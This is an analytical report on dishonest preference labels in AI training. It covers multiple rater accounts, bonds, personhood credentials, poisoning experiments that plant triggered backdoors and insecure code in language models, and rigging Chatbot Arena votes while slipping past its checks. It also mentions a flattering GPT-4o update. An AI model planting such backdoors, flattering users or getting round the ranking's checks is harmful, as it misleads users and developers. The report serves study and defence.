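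At $15 an hour, the median wage in the Communications Workers of America survey, $25 is less than two hours' pay. A platform could probably withhold that much easily from a rater who has already earned it, but a new account has no earnings to forfeit. A rater who cheats from the first task and withdraws the money before anyone reviews the work loses nothing. The platform therefore has to delay the first payments until it has checked some of the work, which is a form of dues.

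The loss of future income also deters cheating, unless a replacement account can earn as much. One person offered AlgorithmWatch's reporters access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. If the offer was genuine and no pay was at stake, the cheat in the example could buy a replacement account with the gains from the old one and break even.

Bonds also put honest raters at risk, because reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers wrongly flag one honest task in 1,000, and a single flag forfeits the bond, a careful rater has a 63% chance of losing it within 1,000 tasks. Requiring several flags protects careful raters, but it lets cheats work longer before they lose the bond, so a larger bond is needed to deter them.

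A platform that keeps forfeited pay also has a financial reason to find misconduct. Friedman and Resnick suggest that entry fees might go to charity, and forfeited bonds could do the same. Locking a worker's account can also withhold pay, even when nobody calls it a penalty. 404 Media reported on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were locked out of their accounts and lost access to records they needed for their taxes. Some also couldn't reach money they had already earned.

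Bonds work best against raters who cheat to save time. A rater who wants to influence the results can accept losing the bond as the price of doing so, and gets the money back if nobody notices. Posting a $25 bond on each of a hundred accounts would tie up $2,500.

### When one person holds several votes

Suppose a platform sends each pair of answers to three accounts, drawn at random from a large pool, and takes the majority vote. If one person controls a share s of the accounts, that person holds all three votes with probability s³ and exactly two with probability 3s²(1 − s). The person therefore decides the outcome for a share 3s² − 2s³ of the pairs, however anyone else votes. The table gives this share for three values of s and for panels of one, three and five accounts. The figures are illustrative and assume that all accounts work at the same speed.

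| Share of accounts in one person's hands | One label per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Extra votes protect well against a person who controls 10% of the accounts, but much less against one who controls 30%. Five labels also cost five times as much as one.

These figures leave out the pairs on which the person has one vote and the two honest raters disagree. With a tenth of the accounts, the person has exactly one vote on 24.3% of pairs. If honest raters disagree 27% of the time, roughly the rate among OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, that vote breaks the tie on another 6.6% of pairs. The person then decides about 9.4% of pairs in total, only slightly less than the 10% they would decide with one label per pair. Collecting several labels per pair therefore mainly protects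 the clear pairs, on which honest raters agree.

Running so many accounts used to take either many people or a great deal of one person's time. A chatbot can now choose between the answers, which removes much of that limit. The platform doesn't need to prove fraud to respond. It can send each pair to only one account in any group that appears to be linked. If it finds all the links, a person with many accounts gets at most one vote per pair. Honest raters who share a computer lose very little under this rule.

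### How well ordinary checks hold up

Douceur proved that in a large network where no central authority vouches for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Without such an authority, the only direct way to show that two accounts belong to different parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. An attacker with ten times the resources the task requires can still pass as ten parties. If the accounts do the task at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of parties. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of others. A platform that relies on referrals from its raters has the same weakness.

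*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could eliminate these attacks completely, but that the certifying authority must still ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. Douceur gave no method for ensuring this. A labelling platform can act as the authority, but it has to find its own method.

**Phone numbers** are the weakest of the common checks. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports prices from the market in text-message verifications, which sellers supply from banks of SIM cards. Over the year to July 2025, passing one phone check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute Japan's higher price to the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

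Purchased verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large supplier and over 90% with another, largely because some suppliers use real SIM cards and others use virtual numbers that platforms have learned to block. But even with one success in five attempts, a US account would cost little more than a dollar, far below the $25 in the earlier example. The index covers more than 500 social and commercial platforms and doesn't single out labelling companies, but a product that asks only for a phone number before it accepts feedback is exposed to fake accounts in much the same way.

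**Identity documents** are harder to obtain in bulk, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that they are less secure than they look. AI tools can produce a realistic picture of a person holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Document checks also require a platform to store sensitive data about its raters, and they exclude people without official identification, who number around 850 million according to an estimate cited in the paper. Many of them presumably live in poorer countries, where labelling companies have recruited heavily.

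**Device and payment matching** looks for accounts that share a computer, an internet connection or a payout account. There are some signs that it works. The Kenyan team coordinator who told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts insisted that the internet connection wasn't the cause, and couldn't work out how Outlier was detecting them. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun banning significantly more people. Outlier says it uses real-time behavioural signals but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how many account rings it misses or how many honest raters it bans.

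Matching can wrongly flag three relatives who share a laptop and a bank account as one person with three accounts. Requiring a separate payment card for each rater would be hard on poorer workers, and Adler and colleagues point out that people can get around card checks with virtual cards.

**Probation** applies the idea of dues directly. A platform can give newcomers fewer tasks, check more of their work, and give their votes less weight. A cheat who loses an account then has to go through probation again, unless they buy an account that has already passed it. Indicator, a publication that investigated a WhatsApp group trading in American TikTok accounts, found that most sellers offered "pre-heated" accounts, ready to earn money. Rater accounts that have passed their tests can be sold in the same way.

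The earlier result about low-stakes dealings suggests giving newcomers useful work, since discarded practice tasks take up their time and benefit nobody. Longer records don't solve the problem of multiple accounts, because, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts, no reputation formula that treats all accounts alike can be immune to Sybil attacks.

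### Personhood credentials

The personhood credential is a modern successor to the unreplaceable pseudonym of 2001. Adler and colleagues define it as a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The holder presents it using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Each site receives a pseudonym that works only there, and neither the issuer nor other sites can connect it with what the person does elsewhere.

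In principle, a rating site could prevent extra votes by allowing only one account per credential, and prevent whitewashing by permanently refusing banned credentials. It wouldn't need to know the rater's name. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution can decide who gets to take part. But a rater could then hold one credential from each issuer. A platform that accepted four issuers would allow each rater up to four accounts, which is still far better than having no limit.

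Few people have such a credential so far. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that World, which scans irises with its own devices, had verified about 18 million people by its own count, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. The European Union requires every member state to offer its residents a digital wallet, with identity data unique to each person within that state. Porcelli proposes building anonymous proofs of personhood on these wallets, but acknowledges that a firm limit per person will not be possible until the wallets restrict each holder to one pseudonym with the issuer. Even a perfect European system would cover only some of the raters in a worldwide pool like NVIDIA's.

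The most informative trial is Idena, a blockchain network meant to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. This is a human version of the simultaneous test in Douceur's proof. The test kept bots out during those years, and even unusually quick people could run only two or three accounts.

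Idena also had a kind of bond, which locked 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, but doing so destroyed the account. Buyers couldn't be sure the seller wouldn't do this just after the sale, so the trade in accounts stayed small.

People rented accounts instead. Operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers" paid participants to show up for the puzzles and hand over their keys, even though the rewards were only $2 to $14 per period for about half an hour's effort. By May 2022, 23 operators, less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. In a rater pool with panels of three, those three operators acting together would have decided about 9.5% of pairs outright. Ohlhaver's coauthors Nikulin and Berman have ties to Idena, which Nikulin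 founded and whose tokens Berman holds, so the unflattering result is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

Idena paid people for holding accounts, whereas labelling platforms pay for work, so control of accounts may not become as concentrated on those platforms. But Idena's experience weakens the case for regular re-authentication, which Adler and colleagues recommend as a defence against the theft and transfer of credentials. Idena's participants personally re-authenticated at least every three weeks, then gave up control of their accounts again.

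*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores "pseudonym parties", in-person events that verify that attendees are people without relying on their identities. People without documents could take part, but an attendee could presumably rent out the credential from the event too.

A credential also can't show who, or what, made a judgement. Porcelli's design is meant to let a program act for a person within that person's quota, so a rater could have a chatbot make the choices. Checks at random moments during paid work would make renting a credential more expensive, because its owner would have to stay nearby, but they would also mean watching honest raters more closely.

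## How many dishonest labels does it take to change a model or a ranking?

Label poisoning is the deliberate submission of false preference labels. Researchers have tried to measure how many false labels someone with one account, or a few hundred accounts, would need to change a model or a ranking. In their experiments, a few hundred false labels sometimes changed a small model's behaviour, and roughly a thousand votes could often move a leading model up or down one place in a simulated public ranking. Other attacks failed with thousands of false labels. The outcome depends largely on whether honest labels cover the same question and whether the model can already produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

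### Why coordination does more harm than carelessness

Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all raters click at random, A's expected share falls to 58%. If that fifth always choose B instead, A's expected share falls to 48% and B wins. No amount of random clicking reverses the expected result, but raters who always choose B reverse it once they make up more than a sixth of the total.

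Collecting more labels solves the problem of careless raters but not of coordinated ones. With 100 labels, chance typically moves A's share by about five percentage points in either direction, so a true 58% can easily look like a tie. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by about half a point, and A's lead is clear despite the careless raters. If the fifth is coordinated instead, 10,000 labels make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

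### Poisoning a preference dataset

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such an attack in *Best-of-Venom*. They imagined a marketing team that wants a chatbot to praise its product or criticise a rival's. They added 3,500 false comparisons to a public preference dataset of 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes (1% of its size), and 2,000 to a public dataset of 44,000 from Anthropic (4.6%). In most of the false comparisons, the winning answer mentioned a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone.

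Reward models with 3 billion parameters trained on the poisoned data scored the attacker's answer higher than the original winner in 80–95% of cases. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

The researchers then had an 11-billion-parameter language model write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answers the reward model scored highest, and repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the share of top-scoring answers that mentioned the target in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. Ten of the 12 attempts at praise ended with the target in at least 95% of answers, while five of the 12 attempts at criticism ended at 3% or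 less.

Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that a model praising Coca-Cola in almost every answer would soon attract attention. Their attacker also had more power than most raters because it wrote the answers as well as the labels. The planted answers went into the earlier stage of training too, in which the model imitates good examples. A reward model trained on clean data rarely picked the planted answers from the poisoned model's output until they were in the majority. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by using separate data sources for the imitation stage and the reward model.

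*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The attacks used a trigger, a phrase that sets off the planted behaviour when it appears in a prompt. One attack altered 3% of a dataset to make models mention a particular company, politician or political topic. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

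Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest. In the Yi 1.5 family, however, the larger model was more resistant. For one model and one target, changing the trigger changed the increase from about 5 points to 97.

Fu and colleagues also tested an attack closer to what a dishonest rater could do. They swapped the winning and losing answers in 5% of a dataset, without rewriting them, and added the trigger to those prompts. When a prompt contained the trigger, the helpfulness of the answers, as scored by a reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points out of 100, but honesty fell by at most 12 points. Without the trigger, scores barely changed, so ordinary testing would miss the attack. A contractor labeling the developer's prompts couldn't add a trigger, but a product user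 writing their own prompts could.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. In their results, the effect appears more modest at the low end. For Llama 3 8B, the fitted curve puts mentions of Tesla at roughly 0.25% of answers when 1% of the data is poisoned and 4.5% when 3% is, an increase of about fourfold with each extra percentage point.

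Methods built to cope with random labelling errors may not stop a coordinated attack. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that instead assume an adversary who can flip a limited number of labels.

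### What ordinary users can do with thumbs

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a product user, who can't write the model's answers, can still carry out such an attack using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Their simulated attacker words prompts so that the model sometimes produces the wanted statement, and gives a thumbs up only when it does.

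The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. Most used KTO, a method that trains on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses rather than on comparisons between two responses. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker's goal | Method | False labels | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
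|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a made-up animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Belief in a made-up animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice tests offered only two options, so guessing would score 50%. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from rejecting the made-up animal to choosing at about the rate of chance. The 65% and 81% results are better evidence that it came to favour the falsehood.

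The model mostly did not repeat the false facts when asked open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. It went back to its earlier answers even when 40% of a 5,000-example dataset was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers, but a developer would probably notice that half the dataset was false.

Insecure code was much easier to plant. The attack got the model to write code that skipped a routine security check when connecting to a financial service. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code and only had to do it more often, whereas a false fact had to displace existing knowledge. If they are right, the more serious risk is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings encourage bad habits a model already has. OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update is consistent with this, since chatbots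 could already flatter without learning it from users.

Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but the 11% with DPO is far below the 51–65% with KTO. The attack worked to some extent under both methods, but most of the evidence for a strong effect comes from KTO.

### Whether the number or the share matters

In the false-news experiment, adding honest labels to dilute the false ones protected the model less than it would have if only the share of false labels mattered. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time in the multiple-choice test, compared with 34% with no poisoned data.

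*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate example answers, some of them poisoned. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

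None of these experiments used preference labels, and all of them used triggers. A trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so adding clean data doesn't offset them. But on a common question, honest raters' labels offset the attacker's. In the earlier example, 20 coordinated labels out of 100 are enough to make B win, while 20 out of 10,000 lower A's share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

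Some mathematics helps to explain why the number matters in one case and the share in the other. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified form of DPO in which a model scores each answer by adding up weighted features. Each label pulls the weights in some direction, and training settles where the pulls balance, apart from a small penalty for moving far from the starting model. Flipping a label changes its pull by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β, where β is a setting that scales the score differences. To make training settle at the attacker's chosen weights, the flips must cancel the total pull g that the clean data and the penalty would exert there:

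number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

If β is 0.1 and the pull has size 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. Adding honest comparisons relevant to the attacker's goal generally strengthens the opposing pull and raises this minimum. Unrelated comparisons don't change it, so a million extra labels on poems and recipes wouldn't protect a model's answers about a little-known company.

The formula gives only a minimum, and an attack may need many more dishonest labels. An attack may even be impossible with the pairs in the dataset. Yang and colleagues give tests that can sometimes prove that no attack of a given size would work.

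A large dataset can also make an attack easier. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model that learns only the weights of a fixed set of features. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different patterns of labels lead to the same weights, and the attacker can pick the pattern that requires flipping the fewest labels. But this attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and choose which labels to change, unlike a contractor who sees only the pairs in their own queue.

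*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers who add their own comparisons to a dataset can succeed with a number of false pairs proportional to its original size. This is an upper limit, and a better attack might need fewer, although Yang and colleagues read it as the number an attacker needs. Nika and colleagues' lower limit for DPO falls as the dataset grows and eventually drops below zero, so for large enough datasets it guarantees nothing.

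The theory and experiments suggest that a large dataset protects a model best on subjects that many honest raters cover. On obscure subjects, a few hundred false labels may be most of the evidence the model gets. Limits on each user have to be strict to prevent this, because even the cap of 200 prompts per user ID that OpenAI used for InstructGPT would let one account supply as many examples as Hillel and colleagues' attacker did.

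### From small models to commercial chatbots

None of these experiments poisoned the feedback of a working commercial chatbot, and there are reasons to expect that to be harder. Hillel and colleagues trained on every poisoned example without filtering. Their attacker's requests followed a few unusual patterns, so a developer that removed near-duplicates or looked for odd prompts would probably catch many of them. Commercial developers also combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other training signals, which may counteract the poisoned ratings. Further training can also weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their triggers, but they didn't test whether any would survive the safety training commercial models go through.

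Larger models aren't necessarily harder to poison, given Fu and colleagues' mixed results. They may even be easier to poison, because they can learn from fewer examples. A stronger model won't necessarily refuse the attacker's requests either. GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43% of Hillel and colleagues' trials, although they didn't then train it. The GPT-4o episode showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change a commercial model, but those ratings came from a very large number of users. A few hundred malicious ratings would be a much weaker signal unless they concerned something that almost nobody else rated.

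### How votes become a ranking

An attacker on a public comparison site only needs to change a model's position in a list, not the model itself. Chatbot Arena calculates that position using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score for all its answers and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. The site then sorts the AI models by score. In the simulations described below, a tie counts as a win for each side.

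On the site's scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests, and one that is 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. Small differences in win rate can therefore decide a close ranking. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 contests against equally strong opponents. About 590 additional votes, all in its favor, would raise its score by 10 points.

Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names from voters to prevent favouritism. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that a simple program could still distinguish a target model's answers from others' by their choice of words, with over 95% accuracy for most models. An attacker can then vote for the target whenever it appears.

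The researchers simulated this attack on past votes rather than the live site. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes. They write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but some moves in the top five took more. Pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125, partly because it already had about 77,500 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked model they tried rose four places with 381 votes, while the fifth-ranked model needed 3,127 to rise as far.

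These figures count only votes in contests that seemed to include the target model. The site picks models more or less at random, so the attacker must go through many other contests to find those. Casting the 696 votes took about 45,000 interactions with the site.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to raise a target model's rank by voting in contests that don't include it. This works because all the scores are calculated together. If model X is just above the target, a vote for model Y over X lowers X's score and may let the target overtake it. The method requires a program that can recognise every model, not just the target.

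Min and colleagues tested the idea on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. They report that a few hundred votes can improve a ranking, but their main results use 20,000. Their count includes every contest, so it should be compared with the number of interactions Huang and colleagues report, not the number of votes.

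Dilution also did little to stop this attack. When Min and colleagues added up to 100,000 votes from ordinary users, the target lost only about one of the places it had gained. The largest gains came under favourable conditions, with the attacker always knowing which models were competing. A more realistic simulation with 25 models produced average gains of three to five places.

### Defences on Chatbot Arena

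Both teams warned the site's operators in the late summer of 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. By early 2025, the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. They told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, although a careful attempt might go undetected.

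These defences differ greatly in how much they would cost an attacker. Huang and colleagues estimate that building the program that recognises the target costs about $440, plus the price of accounts and of each interaction. If the site allowed 100 interactions per account, the 45,000 interactions in the earlier example would take 450 accounts. These would add only $117 at $0.26 each, the average price of a US phone verification in the Cambridge index. Rejecting repeated prompts looks far more effective, because the attacker would have to prepare a new recognition program for every prompt. This would cost $99,000 at Huang and colleagues' estimate of $2.20 per prompt.

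Min and colleagues' results suggest that this figure is too high. Their recognition program also worked on prompts it hadn't been trained on. In a small test with answers from the real site, it correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30, depending on the model and the type of prompt. An attacker with a program like that could use new prompts without paying to retrain it each time.

Another defence is to look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. This works against an attacker who votes for the target and votes at random in contests without it, but an attacker can look normal by following the published ranking in those contests instead. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate.

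Min and colleagues found similar ways around other checks. Suspending accounts that gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. The test for unusual voting patterns also worked at first against a more sophisticated attack, but once the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The researchers also tried discarding votes for a model that was a clear underdog based on past results. Even the strictest version left the target six or seven places higher, and this kind of rule also discards honest votes for an underdog that gave the better answer.

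Rigged votes can affect models as well as rankings if developers train on the site's published vote records. These developers can't screen the voters, so they have to judge which votes to trust from the votes alone.

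## How does a rater pool differ from a consumer review system?

Anyone can read the ratings on shopping and travel sites, so outsiders have been able to study how people fake them. AI developers can rely on that research only where the incentives are similar. Shoppers review products they chose, for other shoppers to read, while paid raters judge whichever pair of answers comes up next, and their labels go into a training file. Users who press thumbs up or down and visitors who vote on sites like Arena fall between the two.

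| | Shop and travel reviews | Paid raters | Thumbs in a chatbot | Votes on public comparison sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to rate? | The reviewer | The platform | The user, who writes the prompt | The visitor writes the prompt, but the site picks the models |
| Who pays? | Usually nobody, sometimes the seller in secret | The developer, often through a vendor | Nobody | Nobody |
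| Who gains from a false rating? | The seller or a rival | Mainly the rater, who saves time | Anyone who wants to change the model | A company with a model in the ranking |
| Is the rating public? | Yes | No | No | Mostly as part of a ranking |
| Has the rater used the thing rated? | Some sites require a purchase | The rater reads the answers but rarely needs them | Yes, but often not yet acted on the answer | Sometimes |
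| Can several people rate the same item? | Yes, but the site can't choose them | Yes, and the platform chooses them | Rarely | They compare the same models on different prompts |
| Who uses the result? | Shoppers | A training program | A training program | The public and developers |

### How businesses fake reviews

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, measured fake hotel reviews without deciding which reviews were fake. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, which made faking more expensive. For each of 2,931 hotels, the researchers subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, and did the same for five-star reviews. If TripAdvisor's users were simply harsher, the gaps would be similar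 for all hotels, so the researchers checked whether they were wider where someone had more to gain from faking.

They expected the most faking from independent hotels with small owners, because a company with many hotels risks the reputation of all of them. On TripAdvisor, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, after allowing for the Expedia comparison. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent, small-owner hotel had about six more bad reviews than an isolated one. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 bad ones.

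These figures are differences between types of hotel, so they don't show how many reviews were fake overall. The evidence for fake bad reviews is stronger than the evidence for fake good ones. TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, and controlling for other hotel characteristics cut the five-star estimates by about half. It is harder to think of an innocent reason why travellers on only one site would dislike hotels with an independent hotel next door.

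*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews using Yelp's own filter, which had marked roughly 16% of reviews as suspicious. The filter is only a rough guide to fraud, since it can catch honest reviews and miss convincing fakes. According to the summary in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), suspicious reviews were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had more competitors nearby.

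He and colleagues then observed the trade itself by having research assistants join private Facebook groups where sellers recruited Amazon customers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. A recruit found the product using keywords from the seller, bought it, and typically waited ten days before posting a detailed five-star review. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission averaging $6.24.

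Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase" because the recruit had bought the product, although many recruits never used or even opened what they bought. A purchase requirement like Expedia's therefore gives much less protection when the seller is willing to refund the purchase.

He et al. calculate when buying a fake review is profitable. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review costs the seller about $19.40, which covers the product and about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission. A genuine sale earns the seller $8 after the commission, so the fake review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 additional sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review must bring in 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for cheaply made goods with a high markup. Praising one's own product also costs less than attacking a rival's, because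 a fake bad review would require buying the rival's product at full price.

In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews roughly doubled and their average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sellers often cut prices and advertised at the same time, so He and colleagues needed a comparison group to isolate the effect of the reviews. They used 74 products whose sellers started recruiting around mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. These products gained almost no additional reviews. Compared with them, the other products had a sales rank number about 31% lower, which means they sold more.

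One-star reviews became more common after the recruiting stopped, apparently because many buyers had expected something better. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of ratings two months after it ended.

### What assigned work changes

A seller's recruit can go straight to the product that needs a good rating, but a paid rater has to wait for a relevant pair to be assigned. Suppose one pair in 10,000 mentions a certain brand. A rater who labels 12 pairs an hour for 40 hours a week would see the brand about once every 21 weeks. Even someone with a hundred such accounts would see it about five times a week. Arena's visitors also have to wait for a particular model to appear, because the site picks the models.

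Random assignment protects much less against broad aims than against narrow ones. A rater who wants chattier or more partisan answers may be able to favor them in a large share of pairs. Product users don't have to wait for a relevant pair, because they can write prompts about their target, as the simulated attackers did in the experiments on thumbs feedback.

Paid raters also may not know whose model they are judging, which makes it harder to favour one company. Scale AI called its Google programme "Bulba Experts", a name that revealed little about the client. But this protection isn't reliable, since the contractors who spoke to 404 Media knew they were working on OpenAI projects.

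A dishonest paid rater has little chance to promote anything in particular, so they have more to gain from saving time. Shoppers with nothing to say usually don't write a review, but raters still have to click something to get paid, so their lack of interest adds noise to the labels instead of reducing their number.

Voluntary reviews have a different problem, self-selection, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write them. Mayzlin and colleagues found that users who had reviewed only one hotel wrote 23% of the TripAdvisor reviews in their data. About 72% of these reviews gave one, two or five stars, compared with about 55% of all reviews. The researchers considered one-time reviews suspicious because a new profile required only an email address, but noted that an unusual stay may also prompt an honest guest to write for the first time. Thumbs ratings probably have the same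 bias, since most people have no reason to rate an ordinary answer. Paid raters also judge ordinary answers, and sometimes have to express a preference they don't have.

Assignment also lets a platform ask several people the same question. To sort products into durable and non-durable ones, He and colleagues asked two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about each product and accepted a classification only if both gave it. About a quarter of the products ended up as "ambiguous". A review site can't make two randomly chosen customers buy the same product, but popular products attract far more ratings than a developer would normally buy for one pair of answers. The average hotel in the TripAdvisor study had 120 reviews.

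A chatbot user who gives an answer a thumbs up or down is usually the only person who saw it. A developer can have paid raters judge the conversation too, but the raters don't know what the user needed, and letting them read the conversation raises privacy concerns.

### Who pays for a false rating, and who notices

A seller has to pay for each fake review. In the $25 example, a hundred fake reviews would cost the seller about $1,940, and Amazon would receive $200 in commission. By contrast, a rater who clicks through a hundred pairs without reading them is paid for each label by the developer that the labels harm, unless somebody catches the rater.

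Sellers can also check that they got what they paid for, because the review is public, and they usually send the refund only after it appears. Someone who bribes a rater to submit false labels can't see them and has to trust the rater or ask for a screenshot, which the rater could fake. Keeping labels private makes bribery harder, as a secret ballot does. It also prevents outsiders from studying label fraud the way Mayzlin, He and their colleagues studied reviews.

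A platform that earns money from sales may have a reason to tolerate inflated ratings. Amazon rarely banned the sellers in He and colleagues' sample or removed their products, and the products kept their better search positions for months. He and colleagues can't tell whether this was weak enforcement or a decision to accept some fraud for short-term profit. Amazon also had a reason to act, since distrust of reviews could hurt sales, and it says it spent over $500 million on reducing fraud and abuse in 2019.

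The fashion retailer Shein faces a more direct accusation of favouring good ratings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy", while similarly worded reviews with one to three stars went through additional screening that could delay or block them. The FTC also accused Shein of suppressing reviews of returned items. Shein settled in November 2026 without admitting liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account.

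An AI developer has no similar reason to want inflated ratings in its training data, because they would make its model worse. But it may accept poor labels to get enough of them on time, especially when checking them would mean paying someone to redo the work. A vendor that charges by the label has a stronger reason to favour volume over quality, at least until the client checks.

Unlike a reward model, shoppers can also protect themselves by ignoring a gushing review or reading the one-star ones first. Mayzlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which bad book reviews affected sales more than good ones, perhaps because readers suspected that more of the good ones were fake. Bad hotel reviews aren't necessarily more trustworthy, though, because a hotel can gain from attacking its neighbour. Authors gain little from attacking other books on the same subject, since people often buy several.

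Standard reward-model training treats every label as sincere, and users of the finished model can't see which labels influenced an answer, so the developer has to remove or down-weight suspicious labels before training. Deleting a label after training doesn't remove its effect on the model. A review site can delete a fake review and recalculate the average immediately, but a developer usually has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

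### How well detection works

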